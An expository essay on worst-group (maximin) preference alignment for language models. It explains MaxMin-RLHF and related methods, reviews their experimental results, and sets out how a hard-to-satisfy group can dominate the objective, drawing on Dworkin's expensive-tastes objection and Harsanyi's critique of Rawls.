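# Expensive tastes and extreme groups when a model is trained for its worst-off group

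## How a model is trained for its worst-off group

Worst-group alignment trains a language model on the preferences of people who disagree. A developer sorts these people into groups, estimates how satisfied each group is with the model's responses, and adjusts the model so that the least satisfied group becomes as satisfied as possible. Ordinary training maximises average satisfaction instead.

The idea of training a model for its worst-off group comes from egalitarian theories of justice, and an old objection to those theories applies here too. A group can be badly off because its tastes are expensive, meaning that it needs more resources, or larger sacrifices from others, than most people do to be equally satisfied. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known version of this objection. For a language model, the worry is that whichever group is hardest to please gains control,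 and that annotators have a reason to misreport how dissatisfied they are.

### Comparisons, rewards and the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for fitting a language model to what people want. It starts with a model that has already been trained on worked examples to follow instructions. The developer shows an annotator a prompt and two responses, and the annotator picks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising good behaviour than at describing it, and comparisons take advantage of this.

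The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often an annotator chooses one response over the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_1)}{\exp r(x,y_1) + \exp r(x,y_2)}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is a network that outputs $r$ for any prompt and response. The developer fits it by searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. Comparisons therefore show how much more a group likes one response than another, but not how satisfied the group is overall. This is harmless with a single reward model, but it matters when someone compares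 the rewards of different groups.

The policy is the trained model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The last stage of RLHF changes the policy so that high-reward responses become more likely. A reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases it without restraint can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a copy of the model from before this stage:

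$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta$ is small, a small error in the reward can therefore cause a large error in behaviour.

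### What one averaged reward does to a minority

Suppose that ten of eleven annotators always choose response A and the eleventh always chooses B. In the pooled data, A wins 91% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.3 in A's favour under the Bradley-Terry formula. Eleven identical annotators who each choose A 91% of the time would produce the same gap.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the best-known worst-group method, analysed this effect in general. Pooled training settles on the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. If two groups' choice probabilities lie a distance $d$ apart, a group with share $\eta$ ends up $(1-\eta)d$ from the pooled result. At 10:1, the minority is ten times as far away as the majority. A further theorem uses this mismatch to give a lower bound on how far the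 pooled policy falls short of one tailored to the group. The paper calls this an impossibility result, which slightly overstates it, because any shared policy, including a maximin one, will fall short of a tailored policy when groups want incompatible things.

The measured effect is still large. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted a single reward model to simulated annotators from two groups, one wanting answers that an elementary school pupil could follow and the other wanting answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted one group's choices with an accuracy of 0.704. Its accuracy for that group fell to 0.488 when the group was outnumbered 2:1, and to 0.42 at 10:1, both below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. About three quarters of the fall had already occurred at 2:1, a modest imbalance.

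Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the pooled reward ranks responses as a Borda count would, by how often a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This differs from majority rule because a response that everybody finds acceptable can beat one that a narrow majority loves. A small group can do tolerably well when such a compromise exists. However, equal group sizes may not guarantee equal treatment. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, and its pooled reward model reached 56% accuracy for one group and only 40 to 41% for the other two. This evidence is weak, since the study used 971 comparisons, a simple logistic regression and no policy training.

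### The maximin objective, step by step

MaxMin-RLHF gives every group $u$ its own reward model $r_u$ and then looks for the policy whose least satisfied group is as satisfied as possible:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \Big\{ \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}$$

This is the maximin objective. The size of a group appears nowhere in it. The algorithm runs as follows.

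1. Choose the number of groups and start with one rough reward model for each.
2. Assign every annotator to the reward model that makes that annotator's recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of its own annotators. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
4. Let the current policy answer a batch of prompts and compute the average reward of each group. The group with the lowest average is the worst off.
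5. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, less the penalty for leaving the reference model. Return to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique for sorting data into hidden clusters. The developer doesn't need to know annotators' age, country or politics, because these steps group people by their choices. In the paper's tests, every annotator was in the right cluster by the fourth round. The policy update uses proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method that changes the policy in small steps.

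Step 4 needs the most care because it compares reward levels across separately fitted models, and the comparisons used to fit those models don't determine the levels. The worst-off group may change from one round to the next, and the updates then alternate between groups. A group that stays worst off throughout receives every update.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF by training GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. Four fifths of the feedback favoured positive sentiment and one fifth favoured brevity. Training on a single reward produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the test shows that the method can find a response that suits everyone when one exists.

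The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators in three pairs of groups and also judged the results. Each win rate below is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, applying a group's stated preference, favoured the trained model over the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell lists the larger group's win rate first.

| Wishes of the two groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
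|---|---|---|---|
| Fit for a school pupil / for a PhD student only | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / fully informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

At 10:1, training with a single reward model left every minority worse off than the original model did. MaxMin-RLHF raised the minorities' scores by 10 to 15 points with no visible loss for the majorities, even though the instructions given to GPT-4 for each pair were close to opposites. This was probably possible because a response can be better than the original model's for both groups without coming near what either of them asked for. Balancing the data between the two groups recovered a good part of the minorities' loss without a maximin rule. MaxMin-RLHF still scored 8 points higher than balanced data for the group that wanted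 PhD-level answers, but only two or three points higher for the other two minorities, and differences that small mean little with 50 test prompts. None of these experiments deliberately made one group much harder to satisfy than the other, which is the case the expensive-tastes objection concerns.

### A version without reward models

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea without fitting explicit reward models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy straight from the comparisons. DPO relies on the closed form given earlier: if the best policy is the reference model multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then the ratio of policy to reference model already contains the reward. The DPO loss is high when the policy has failed to raise the preferred response relative to the rejected one.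 Group Robust Preference Optimization minimises that loss for the group where it is highest:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}(\pi, D_g) \;=\; \min_\pi \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}(\pi, D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. At each step the algorithm draws a comparison from some group, raises that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, rescales all the weights, and then updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. It also adjusts for the number of comparisons, so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage just because they are drawn less often. The weight therefore moves gradually towards badly served groups, whereas MaxMin-RLHF switches all of it to one group at a time.

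Two features make this method differ more from MaxMin-RLHF than it appears from the formulas. First, a group is now "worst off" when the policy fits its choices badly, which can happen because the group is neglected or its choices are hard to learn. Second, the prompt contains the group's label, so the model can answer different groups differently. The groups then compete for training effort and model capacity, but they do not have to share a single response.

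For a realistic test, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used a variant of the method with a squared loss and treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred response. The weights rose for the two countries the model had served worst at the start. Among the five countries, the highest loss fell and the lowest accuracy rose. The researchers acknowledge that the method gains little when groups are balanced and similarly difficult, and that the worst-case objective can be too conservative and lower average performance.

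### Leximin and the case for the worst-off group

Maximin can rank two policies equally even when one is better for some group and worse for none. Suppose one policy gives three groups rewards of 2, 5 and 9, and another gives them 2, 7 and 9. Maximin ranks these equally because the lowest reward is 2 in both. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off group, then the third, and so on, so it ranks the second policy higher. It never allows a loss to the worst-off group for the sake of gains to other groups, however large.

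Both rules closely resemble the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, note that readers generally take the principle to be leximin, but that Rawls meant to give priority to the combined benefits of a least advantaged group that is wider than the very worst-off individuals. Worst-group training is closer in this respect to Rawls than to strict leximin over persons, because each group's reward is an average over its members, so a badly off person in a well-off group gets no special priority.

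The main reason to train a model for its worst-off group is that, in an average, small gains to most people can outweigh large losses to a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the people whose feedback counts, a gain of 1 for everybody else outweighs any loss of less than 19 for each member of the group. If the group makes up 0.1%, the threshold rises to 999. Any loss to the group, however large, becomes negligible in the average if the rest of the population is large enough.

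Counting every person equally is a respectable reason to give a small group a small weight, but RLHF does not count people equally. A group's weight in pooled training is its share of the comparisons, which depends on whom the developer hired. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when labels are pooled from unrepresentative contractors, the policy optimises an implicit aggregation rule that nobody chose as an account of society's preferences. Counting people equally also wouldn't limit how often the same people lose. A minority with settled tastes can be outvoted on prompt after prompt when it has to share a model with the majority.

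Group size still matters in practice under maximin, because a smaller group supplies less data for training its reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the minority came near parity. In a related test, where the true rewards set a ceiling of 0.808, the minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.673 at a 20% share to 0.590 at 1%. The paper's method raised the score at 1% to 0.687 by learning the traits that groups share from everyone's comparisons and only the differences from each group's own. On school mathematics problems, it helped when the minority was very small but did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at shares of 15 and 20%.

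### Current use

Mukherjee and colleagues call MaxMin-RLHF the "de-facto framework" for handling diverse preferences fairly, which describes its standing among researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes some of the work connecting such methods to social choice as preprint-level rather than settled practice. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the game-theoretic formulation of MaxMin-RLHF as research, not as the method widely deployed systems use.

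Researchers have also extended the worst-case idea beyond groups of people. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one model to follow any stated mix of aims, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful, against an adversary that keeps shifting the training towards the mixes the model currently serves worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies welfare objectives earlier, when deciding whose feedback to collect. *TriAlign* (2026) keeps the concern for small groups but uses a softer rule. It maximises the product of the groups' rewards, which penalises very low rewards without giving the lowest one absolute priority. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) derive max-min protection as a special case of maximising total welfare under a limit on harm to individuals.

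Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, depart furthest from the original set-up. Their method uses what a system knows about its users to give different groups different responses, and guarantees every group a result close to a benchmark based on the best single distribution of responses for that group. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's best achievable welfare was 1.08 times what it received, compared with 1.28 times under a method that treats everyone alike. The improvement depends on group membership carrying information about tastes. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it carries none, no method of this kind can improve on the worst-case guarantee available when everyone gets the same distribution of responses.

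## Why a group that is hard to satisfy gains control

In this example, group A makes up 70% of a population, group B 25% and group C 5%. A developer wants one model for all three groups and can train it to respond in three styles. The table gives each group's reward for each style, assuming that rewards are comparable across groups, which critics dispute.

| Style | A (70%) | B (25%) | C (5%) | Population average | Lowest reward |
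|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8.1 | 1 |
| y | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5.8 | 2 |
| z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

Training on the population average selects style x, while maximin selects style z, where the lowest reward is 3. Compared with x, C gains 2, A loses 6 and B loses 4. Weighted by population, the gain is 0.1 and the losses total 5.2, so A and B together lose 52 units of reward for every unit that C gains. Mixing styles doesn't help, because C's reward reaches 3 only if every response is in style z.

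A group's ceiling is the highest reward that any available policy could give it. A's ceiling is 9, B's is 7 and C's is 3. C gains control because its ceiling is low.

### Maximin as a game against an adversary

Maximin has an equivalent form as a game. The developer chooses a policy $\pi$, and an imaginary adversary then chooses how much weight $\alpha_g$ each group receives:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\alpha} \; \sum_g \alpha_g\, r_g(\pi), \qquad \alpha_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1$$

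Here $r_g(\pi)$ is the average reward of group $g$ under the policy $\pi$. The adversary minimizes the weighted sum by putting all the weight on the group with the lowest reward. The sum then equals that lowest reward, which is what maximin maximizes.

C's reward is below A's and B's in styles x and y and equal to theirs in z. C is therefore strictly the worst off under any policy that sometimes uses x or y, and all the weight falls on it. (If the policy uses only z, the groups tie, and any weights with at least 75% on C support the same choice.) The sum reduces to $r_C(\pi)$, and the rewards of A and B drop out of the objective. The penalty for leaving the reference model is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect this result. Maximin training on this population therefore produces the same policy as ordinary RLHF on C's feedback alone. If the reference model uses the three styles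 equally often and $\beta = 1$, that policy uses z 67% of the time, y 24% and x 9%. Training on the population's average reward would produce a policy that uses x 90% of the time.

A group's leverage is its share of the weight in the training objective divided by its share of the population. C has 5% of the population and all of the weight, so its leverage is 20. A and B have none. A modest bonus for small groups would not have this effect. If a developer fixed the weights in advance and kept those of A and B in proportion to their sizes, x would remain the best style until C's weight passed 71%, and z would become the best only above 75%.

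The developer does get a guarantee in return. Lee and colleagues, whose adversary weights mixes of aims instead of groups of people, note that the worst-case value is a lower bound on the average under any fixed weighting the adversary could have chosen. Style z yields an average of 3 whatever the population looks like, whereas x would yield only 1 if everyone belonged to C. This guarantee is very useful to a developer who doesn't know who will use the model. For a developer who knows that the shares are 70, 25 and 5%, it mostly covers populations that don't exist.

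### A low ceiling and neglect

Suppose a group D of the same size replaces C. D also gets a reward of 1 from style x, but a fourth style, v, would give 9 to D, 8.5 to A and 6.8 to B. Moving from x to v raises D's reward by 8 and lowers A's by 0.5 and B's by 0.2. D was badly off only because nobody had trained the model with D in mind.

The population average is 8.1 for both v and x, so training on averages does not favor the change. Worst-group methods are meant to correct this kind of neglect. Chakraborty and colleagues raised the scores of their simulated minorities without visibly lowering the majorities' scores, but those minorities were in D's position, not C's.

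At the start of training, C and D look the same. Each gets 1 while everybody else gets 7 or more, and the algorithm compares only current rewards, so it gives either group all of the weight. As training goes on, D's reward climbs quickly until it matches B's, and D loses its priority. The best maximin policy for A, B and D uses style v about 73% of the time and x otherwise, which leaves B and D level at 6.85. At that point the adversary puts 98% of the weight on B and 2% on D, which is less than half of D's population share. C, by contrast, keeps all of its weight because attempts to help it achieve so little. The objective has no term for what A and B lose along the way, so training can impose the full losses of helping C on them before the difference between the two cases becomes visible.

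A group with a low ceiling can also crowd out a neglected one. Suppose that C and D are in the same population and that D currently gets 4. C can never get more than 3, so D is never the worst off, and maximin gives no reason to raise D from 4 to 9. Brodkey and colleagues make the general point that, under Group Robust Preference Optimization, a group whose training loss is below the maximum can still be far from the best result it could have had. Leximin would take D into account, but only when choosing among policies that keep C at its ceiling.

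Gopinadh and colleagues propose that an alignment method is procedurally fair only if the way its learning objective is constructed does not systematically disadvantage any group. They use this standard to criticize averaging, which does disadvantage D. By the same standard, maximin disadvantages A and B whenever a group like C is present.

C's preferences are also weaker than A's, in that C's rewards run from 1 to 3 and A's from 3 to 9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, members of C would choose z over x 88% of the time, while members of A would choose x over z 99.8% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues state a related lemma, that the worst-off group under maximin is the one whose own best policy is spread most evenly over the possible responses. This can't be true in general, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards can stop it from being the worst off without changing its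 own best policy. But it is true of A, B and C, where the group that takes control has the least decided choices.

### The objection, premise by premise

The expensive-tastes objection to worst-group training needs all of the following premises.

1. A common scale measures the rewards of all groups, so that it makes sense to call C worse off than A.
2. Some group has a low ceiling, meaning that no available policy gives it what other groups get easily.
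3. The ceiling is low because of what the group wants.
4. Raising the group to its ceiling takes a great deal from other people.
5. Maximin keeps all the weight on this group until the group reaches its ceiling or another group falls to its level.
6. Wanting things that are hard to provide does not by itself entitle a group to so much weight.

It follows that maximin can hand control of a shared model to a group that has no good claim to it.

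The premise about maximin's weights is arithmetic, but the premises about ceilings and losses to other groups depend on the population and the model. The cause of a low ceiling is also easy to misidentify. A group that writes in a language the model handles badly will get low rewards from every response style, even if its tastes are ordinary. Improving the model's command of the language would raise the group's ceiling, and the objection is no reason to reduce the group's weight in the meantime.

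Dworkin's argument supports the moral premise. Someone who thinks justice requires people to be equally satisfied, whatever they happen to want, will reject that premise and accept z. They will conclude from the 52 to 1 ratio only that justice requires large sacrifices in this population.

### Harsanyi's cases

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi objected to maximin by describing three choices in which Rawls's difference principle seemed to him plainly wrong, for reasons unrelated to taste.

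- Two patients are critically ill with pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. The drug would return one of them to normal health. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer.
- A society can spend its surplus on advanced mathematics for someone with exceptional talent and a consuming interest in the subject, or on training for someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it.
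- A very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person. The society can pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most gifted members.

In each case the difference principle favours the person who is worse off. Harsanyi thought that both utilitarianism and common sense favour the person who would benefit more. The treatment case is closest to C's, because the benefit is tiny and any number of others may lose any amount. But all three worse-off people have low ceilings because of illness or disability, and most readers will feel that this gives them a stronger claim than a demanding taste would. If absolute priority is wrong even for them, it is harder to defend for C.

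Rawls knew of these implications and accepted them. He thought they followed from Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends and never only as means. Harsanyi answered that denying somebody a resource they had no prior right to isn't using them as a means. He added that if it were, sacrificing one person's very important need to another's trivial need would be a worse violation.

Rawls also replied that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi thought this reply inept, since the cases can be scaled up. A health service has to decide whether to give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked what number of people could mark the boundary between the two kinds of principle. Even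 if the reply is right, it does little to defend worst-group training, because a model that answers millions of people operates on a large scale.

In the same paper, Harsanyi also attacked maximin as a rule for decisions under uncertainty. Someone who followed it could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. He argued that following the rule amounts to giving the worst possibility a probability of one, or nearly one. The adversary similarly turns C's 5% share into a 100% weight. However, Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and gave reasons for the former that don't rely on the latter. A developer who adopts maximin out of fairness can therefore set the street-crossing argument aside, but the three cases still apply.

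The most practical reply to Harsanyi is that real choices rarely have such payoffs. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that maximin and utilitarianism would have very similar consequences in the real world, though he conceded that maximin would be unacceptable in a world where their consequences differed. Harsanyi agreed that the two usually coincide, and recommended maximin as an approximation for problems such as setting income tax rates. But he disagreed with Arrow about how often they diverge, and thought that they do in some important cases.

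For a trained policy, there is a reason to side with Harsanyi on this. Suppose that the developer can vary responses smoothly from style x to style z, with a dial $t$ that runs from 0 to 1, and that

$$r_A = 9 - 6t, \qquad r_B = 7 - 4t, \qquad r_C = 3 - 2(1-t)^2$$

The endpoints are the same as before. C is the worst off at every setting below 1, so maximin turns the dial all the way to 1. Over the first tenth of the turn, each member of A loses 0.6 and each member of C gains 0.38, which many people would accept. Over the last tenth, each member of A loses another 0.6, but each member of C gains only 0.02. As C approaches its ceiling, its gains shrink towards zero while A's losses continue at the same rate, so the amount A loses for each further unit C gains grows without limit. This doesn't depend on unusual numbers. Whenever a group stays worst off up to the top of a smooth curve, the final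 steps of optimisation have the payoffs of Harsanyi's treatment case. The penalty for leaving the reference model may stop the policy short of the end, but the stopping point doesn't depend on how much A and B are losing.

### Group size and group boundaries

C's influence doesn't depend on its size. If C were half the population or one person in a million, the lowest rewards of the three styles would still be 1, 2 and 3.

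Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) study this feature in *Fair mixing*, using a simple voting model. Each person likes or dislikes each of several outcomes, the rule picks a mixture of outcomes, and a person's satisfaction is the share of the mixture that they like. Their egalitarian rule, leximin, is clone invariant, meaning that it treats a group of people with identical preferences as one person. Someone who shares another voter's preferences can therefore abstain without changing the result. If 99 people like only outcome *a* and one person likes only outcome *b*, the rule gives each outcome half of the time. A rule that gave each group influence in proportion to its size would give *b* 1% of the time.

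The number of people in each group doesn't matter here because a language model's policy is a set of probabilities, so it can mix *a* and *b*. If leximin had to choose one outright, it would choose *a*, which would leave one person at the bottom instead of 99.

Aziz and colleagues think clone invariance sometimes makes sense, as when a club has to offer its members important training and each kind of member needs some access. But they think the number of speakers should definitely matter when a public broadcaster divides its airtime between languages. A general-purpose model does both kinds of work. It explains medication to people who may have nobody else to ask, and it also adopts a tone of voice.

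If a group's size doesn't matter, the outcome depends heavily on how groups are defined. Suppose the developer sorts people by country and that C's members live among B's. The merged group's average rewards are 6.0 for x, 5.3 for y and 3 for z, and maximin now picks x. C has lost its control over the outcome, although nobody's preferences have changed. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this by clustering annotators according to their choices, which tends to isolate unusual groups. A and B rank the three styles in the same order, while C ranks them in reverse, so even an algorithm limited to two clusters would merge A with B and leave C on its own. This protects a neglected minority that demographic categories would hide. It also means that a small faction with extreme preferences is likely to get its own reward model, which could then determine the whole objective.

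### How the trade differs from levelling down

A different complaint often made about egalitarian rules is that they make some people worse off without benefiting anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and find it in many standard fairness methods. For example, a cancer-screening system can reach equal detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve well. They count this as levelling down because the better-off group's losses do not cause any gain for the worse-off group.

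Moving from x to a style that gives every group a reward of 1 would be levelling down, because A would lose 8, B would lose 6 and C would gain nothing. A rule that minimised the gap between groups would rank this style above x. Leximin would rank it below x, and maximin would rank the two equally.

The move from x to z involves a trade-off. C gains 2, and no available style gives C that much while leaving A and B with more than 3. Critics of z therefore have to argue that C's gain does not justify the losses to A and B, which is harder than showing that a loss is pointless. Their argument also depends on which styles are available. If somebody found a style with rewards of 9, 7 and 3, leximin would select it and the conflict would end. Plain maximin would rank it equal to z, and could leave A and B losing 6 and 4 with no benefit to C.

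### Leverage depends on estimated rewards

The discussion so far has assumed that the rewards are known exactly. In practice the developer estimates them, and a small group's reward model is trained on little data. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a bound on the estimation error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. If a group's share of a fixed-size dataset falls from 20% to 1%, it has a twentieth as many comparisons, and the bound is about 4.5 times as large.

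The minority in their film-review test fared worse as its share of the data fell. Their test on school mathematics problems is more informative about conflict, because the groups wanted nearly opposite things. Each group's score depended 20% on a correct answer, with the other 80% depending on brevity for the majority and on elaborate, step-by-step explanation for the minority. The table shows how the minority fared when the policy was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model. Each win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the minority's true reward was higher for MaxMin-RLHF than for a maximin policy trained on the true rewards.

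| Minority's share of the data | Minority's score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 19.9 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 11.4 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 30.5 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 31.7 |
| Policy trained on true rewards | 0.415 | – |

The pattern is uneven, with the lowest score at 5% rather than 1%, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, the minority did clearly better at 15% and 20% than at any smaller share, and at 5% it got only a third of what maximin would have given it with perfect information.

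These results weaken the objection in one respect: a tiny group with extreme tastes has less control than it does in the game, because the weight goes to its reward model, and a poor reward model represents the group badly. But they also strengthen the objection, because the other groups don't get the weight back. The policy still moves away from what they want, towards whatever the faulty reward model scores highly. Mukherjee and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF on skewed film-review data as suboptimal for both groups. If C gains nothing from the move while A and B lose, the result is accidental levelling down. The handicap comes from having few comparisons, not few people, so a small group that supplied a lot of feedback would escape it.

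### Evidence from groups with real disagreements

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, used survey data from real populations instead of simulated annotators, whose preferences are set by the researcher. One dataset covers people in different countries, and the other covers American groups defined by traits such as religion, income and party. The model had to predict the distribution of answers to a survey question or rank the answers by popularity. Each group's reward measured how close the output came to that group's own answers, as estimated by a separate model. The researchers trained three small open models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and compared three ways of combining the groups' rewards: the average, the minimum, and their own adaptive rule, which gives more weight to badly served groups but always leaves some weight on the rest.

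The minimum rule usually did worse than the adaptive rule, even for the worst-off group. It learns from one group at a time and discards the feedback from all the others, which Srewa and colleagues suggest can stall learning once the worst group improves. Expensive tastes don't explain the result, and there was little sign of a low ceiling. After adaptive training, one of the models scored between 0.88 and 0.89 for each of eight countries, including Nigeria, Germany and India, so a single set of answers could suit all eight about equally well. These countries were in D's position.

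One result does resemble C's case. On the ranking task with American groups, Llama-3.2-3B had a worst-group score of 0.294 and an average of 0.434 under the minimum rule, compared with 0.285 and 0.499 under the adaptive rule. The worst-off group gained 0.009, while the average fell by 0.065, about seven times as much. A gain of 0.009 in a single configuration could easily be noise, and Srewa and colleagues did not set out to give any group a low ceiling. A direct test of the objection would fix one group's ceiling well below the others' and record every group's gains and losses during training.

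## Dworkin's argument from expensive tastes

The objection's moral premise, that a demanding taste gives nobody a claim to more, comes from a debate about income. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, imagined two people with the same income. One is satisfied with water and soy flour, while the other is desperate without plovers' eggs and pre-phylloxera claret (red Bordeaux from before an insect pest ruined French vineyards in the nineteenth century). If we compare people by satisfaction, the claret drinker is worse off and has a claim to more money, but if we compare them by income, the two are equally well off.

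Arrow used the example in a review of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which compares people by their incomes, liberties and similar goods. He doubted that this comparison was enough, and was not attacking equality of satisfaction. He admitted that the claret example might look facetious, then described a person with haemophilia who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be as safe from bleeding as other people. An equal income would not make that person equal to others. Comparing incomes seems right for the claret drinker but wrong for the haemophiliac, and the reverse seems true of comparing satisfaction.

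### Equality of welfare and Louis

In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) argued that people who care about equality should not want equal welfare. Under equality of welfare, a society moves resources between people until no further transfer would make their welfare more equal. Arneson, in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*, calls this a utilitarian version of egalitarianism. It keeps the utilitarian idea that welfare is what counts, but equalises welfare instead of maximising the total.

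Equality of welfare is appealing because money matters for what it does for people's lives, so a society that equalised only bank balances would seem to mistake means for ends. It also seems to explain why disabled people should often get more than others. Dworkin first questioned it with the example of a wealthy father drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one needs money for a political career, one is a sculptor who works in costly materials, and one is a poet with modest needs. If the father wants his children to have equal welfare, he will leave the poet the least. Most people would accept a larger share for the blind child but resist one for the playboy. Dworkin thought the politician and the sculptor fell somewhere in between.

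The playboy might have been born that way, so Dworkin later considered Louis, a man who acquires his taste on purpose. Louis lives in a society where everyone has equal welfare and happens to have equal wealth. He teaches himself to need plovers' eggs and ancient claret. After that, he can no longer reach an ordinary level of welfare on an ordinary income.

Suppose that 100 people share 1,000 units of resources equally, and that each unit gives its owner one unit of welfare. Everyone has a welfare of 10. Louis then trains his palate and needs five units of resources for each unit of welfare, so his equal share gives him a welfare of only 2. Equality of welfare would raise his share to about 48 units and leave the other 99 people with about 9.6 units each, which gives everyone a welfare of about 9.6.

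The argument then runs as follows.

1. Equality of welfare requires society to compensate anyone whose welfare is below other people's, whatever the reason.
2. Louis's welfare is below other people's because he has cultivated an expensive taste.
3. So equality of welfare requires society to compensate Louis.
4. The compensation comes out of the shares of people who have done nothing to owe it to him.
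5. Equality does not require people to give up part of their shares for such a reason.
6. So equality of welfare is not what we want when we want equality.

Louis's own welfare has fallen from 10 to 9.6 along with everyone else's. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, points out that choosing such a taste is on its face irrational, which raises the question of whether anyone need worry about it. Louis would do better if he only pretended to need claret and spent his 48 units on ordinary food, since his welfare would then be 48. But Dworkin wanted an honest Louis, and *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, a 1995 master's thesis, reconstructs the motives Dworkin gave him. If society equalises enjoyment, Louis may care about something else. He may believe that a life of refined taste is better even if he enjoys it slightly less, and the compensation lets him lead it at other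 people's expense.

Suppose instead that society equalises how valuable people judge their own lives to be. If Louis still thinks his old life was as good as he once believed, he has no claim, because he can go back to it. If he now thinks it was worth little, he is asking only for what he would have received from the start had he realised this earlier. A society committed to equal welfare can hardly refuse him just because he has thought harder about how to live.

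Dworkin concluded that the only ground for refusing Louis is that he is asking for more than his fair share. Louis may use his own share however he likes, but he may not take from other people's. "Fair share" has to be defined independently of welfare, because if it meant the share that makes Louis's welfare equal to other people's, he wouldn't have enough.

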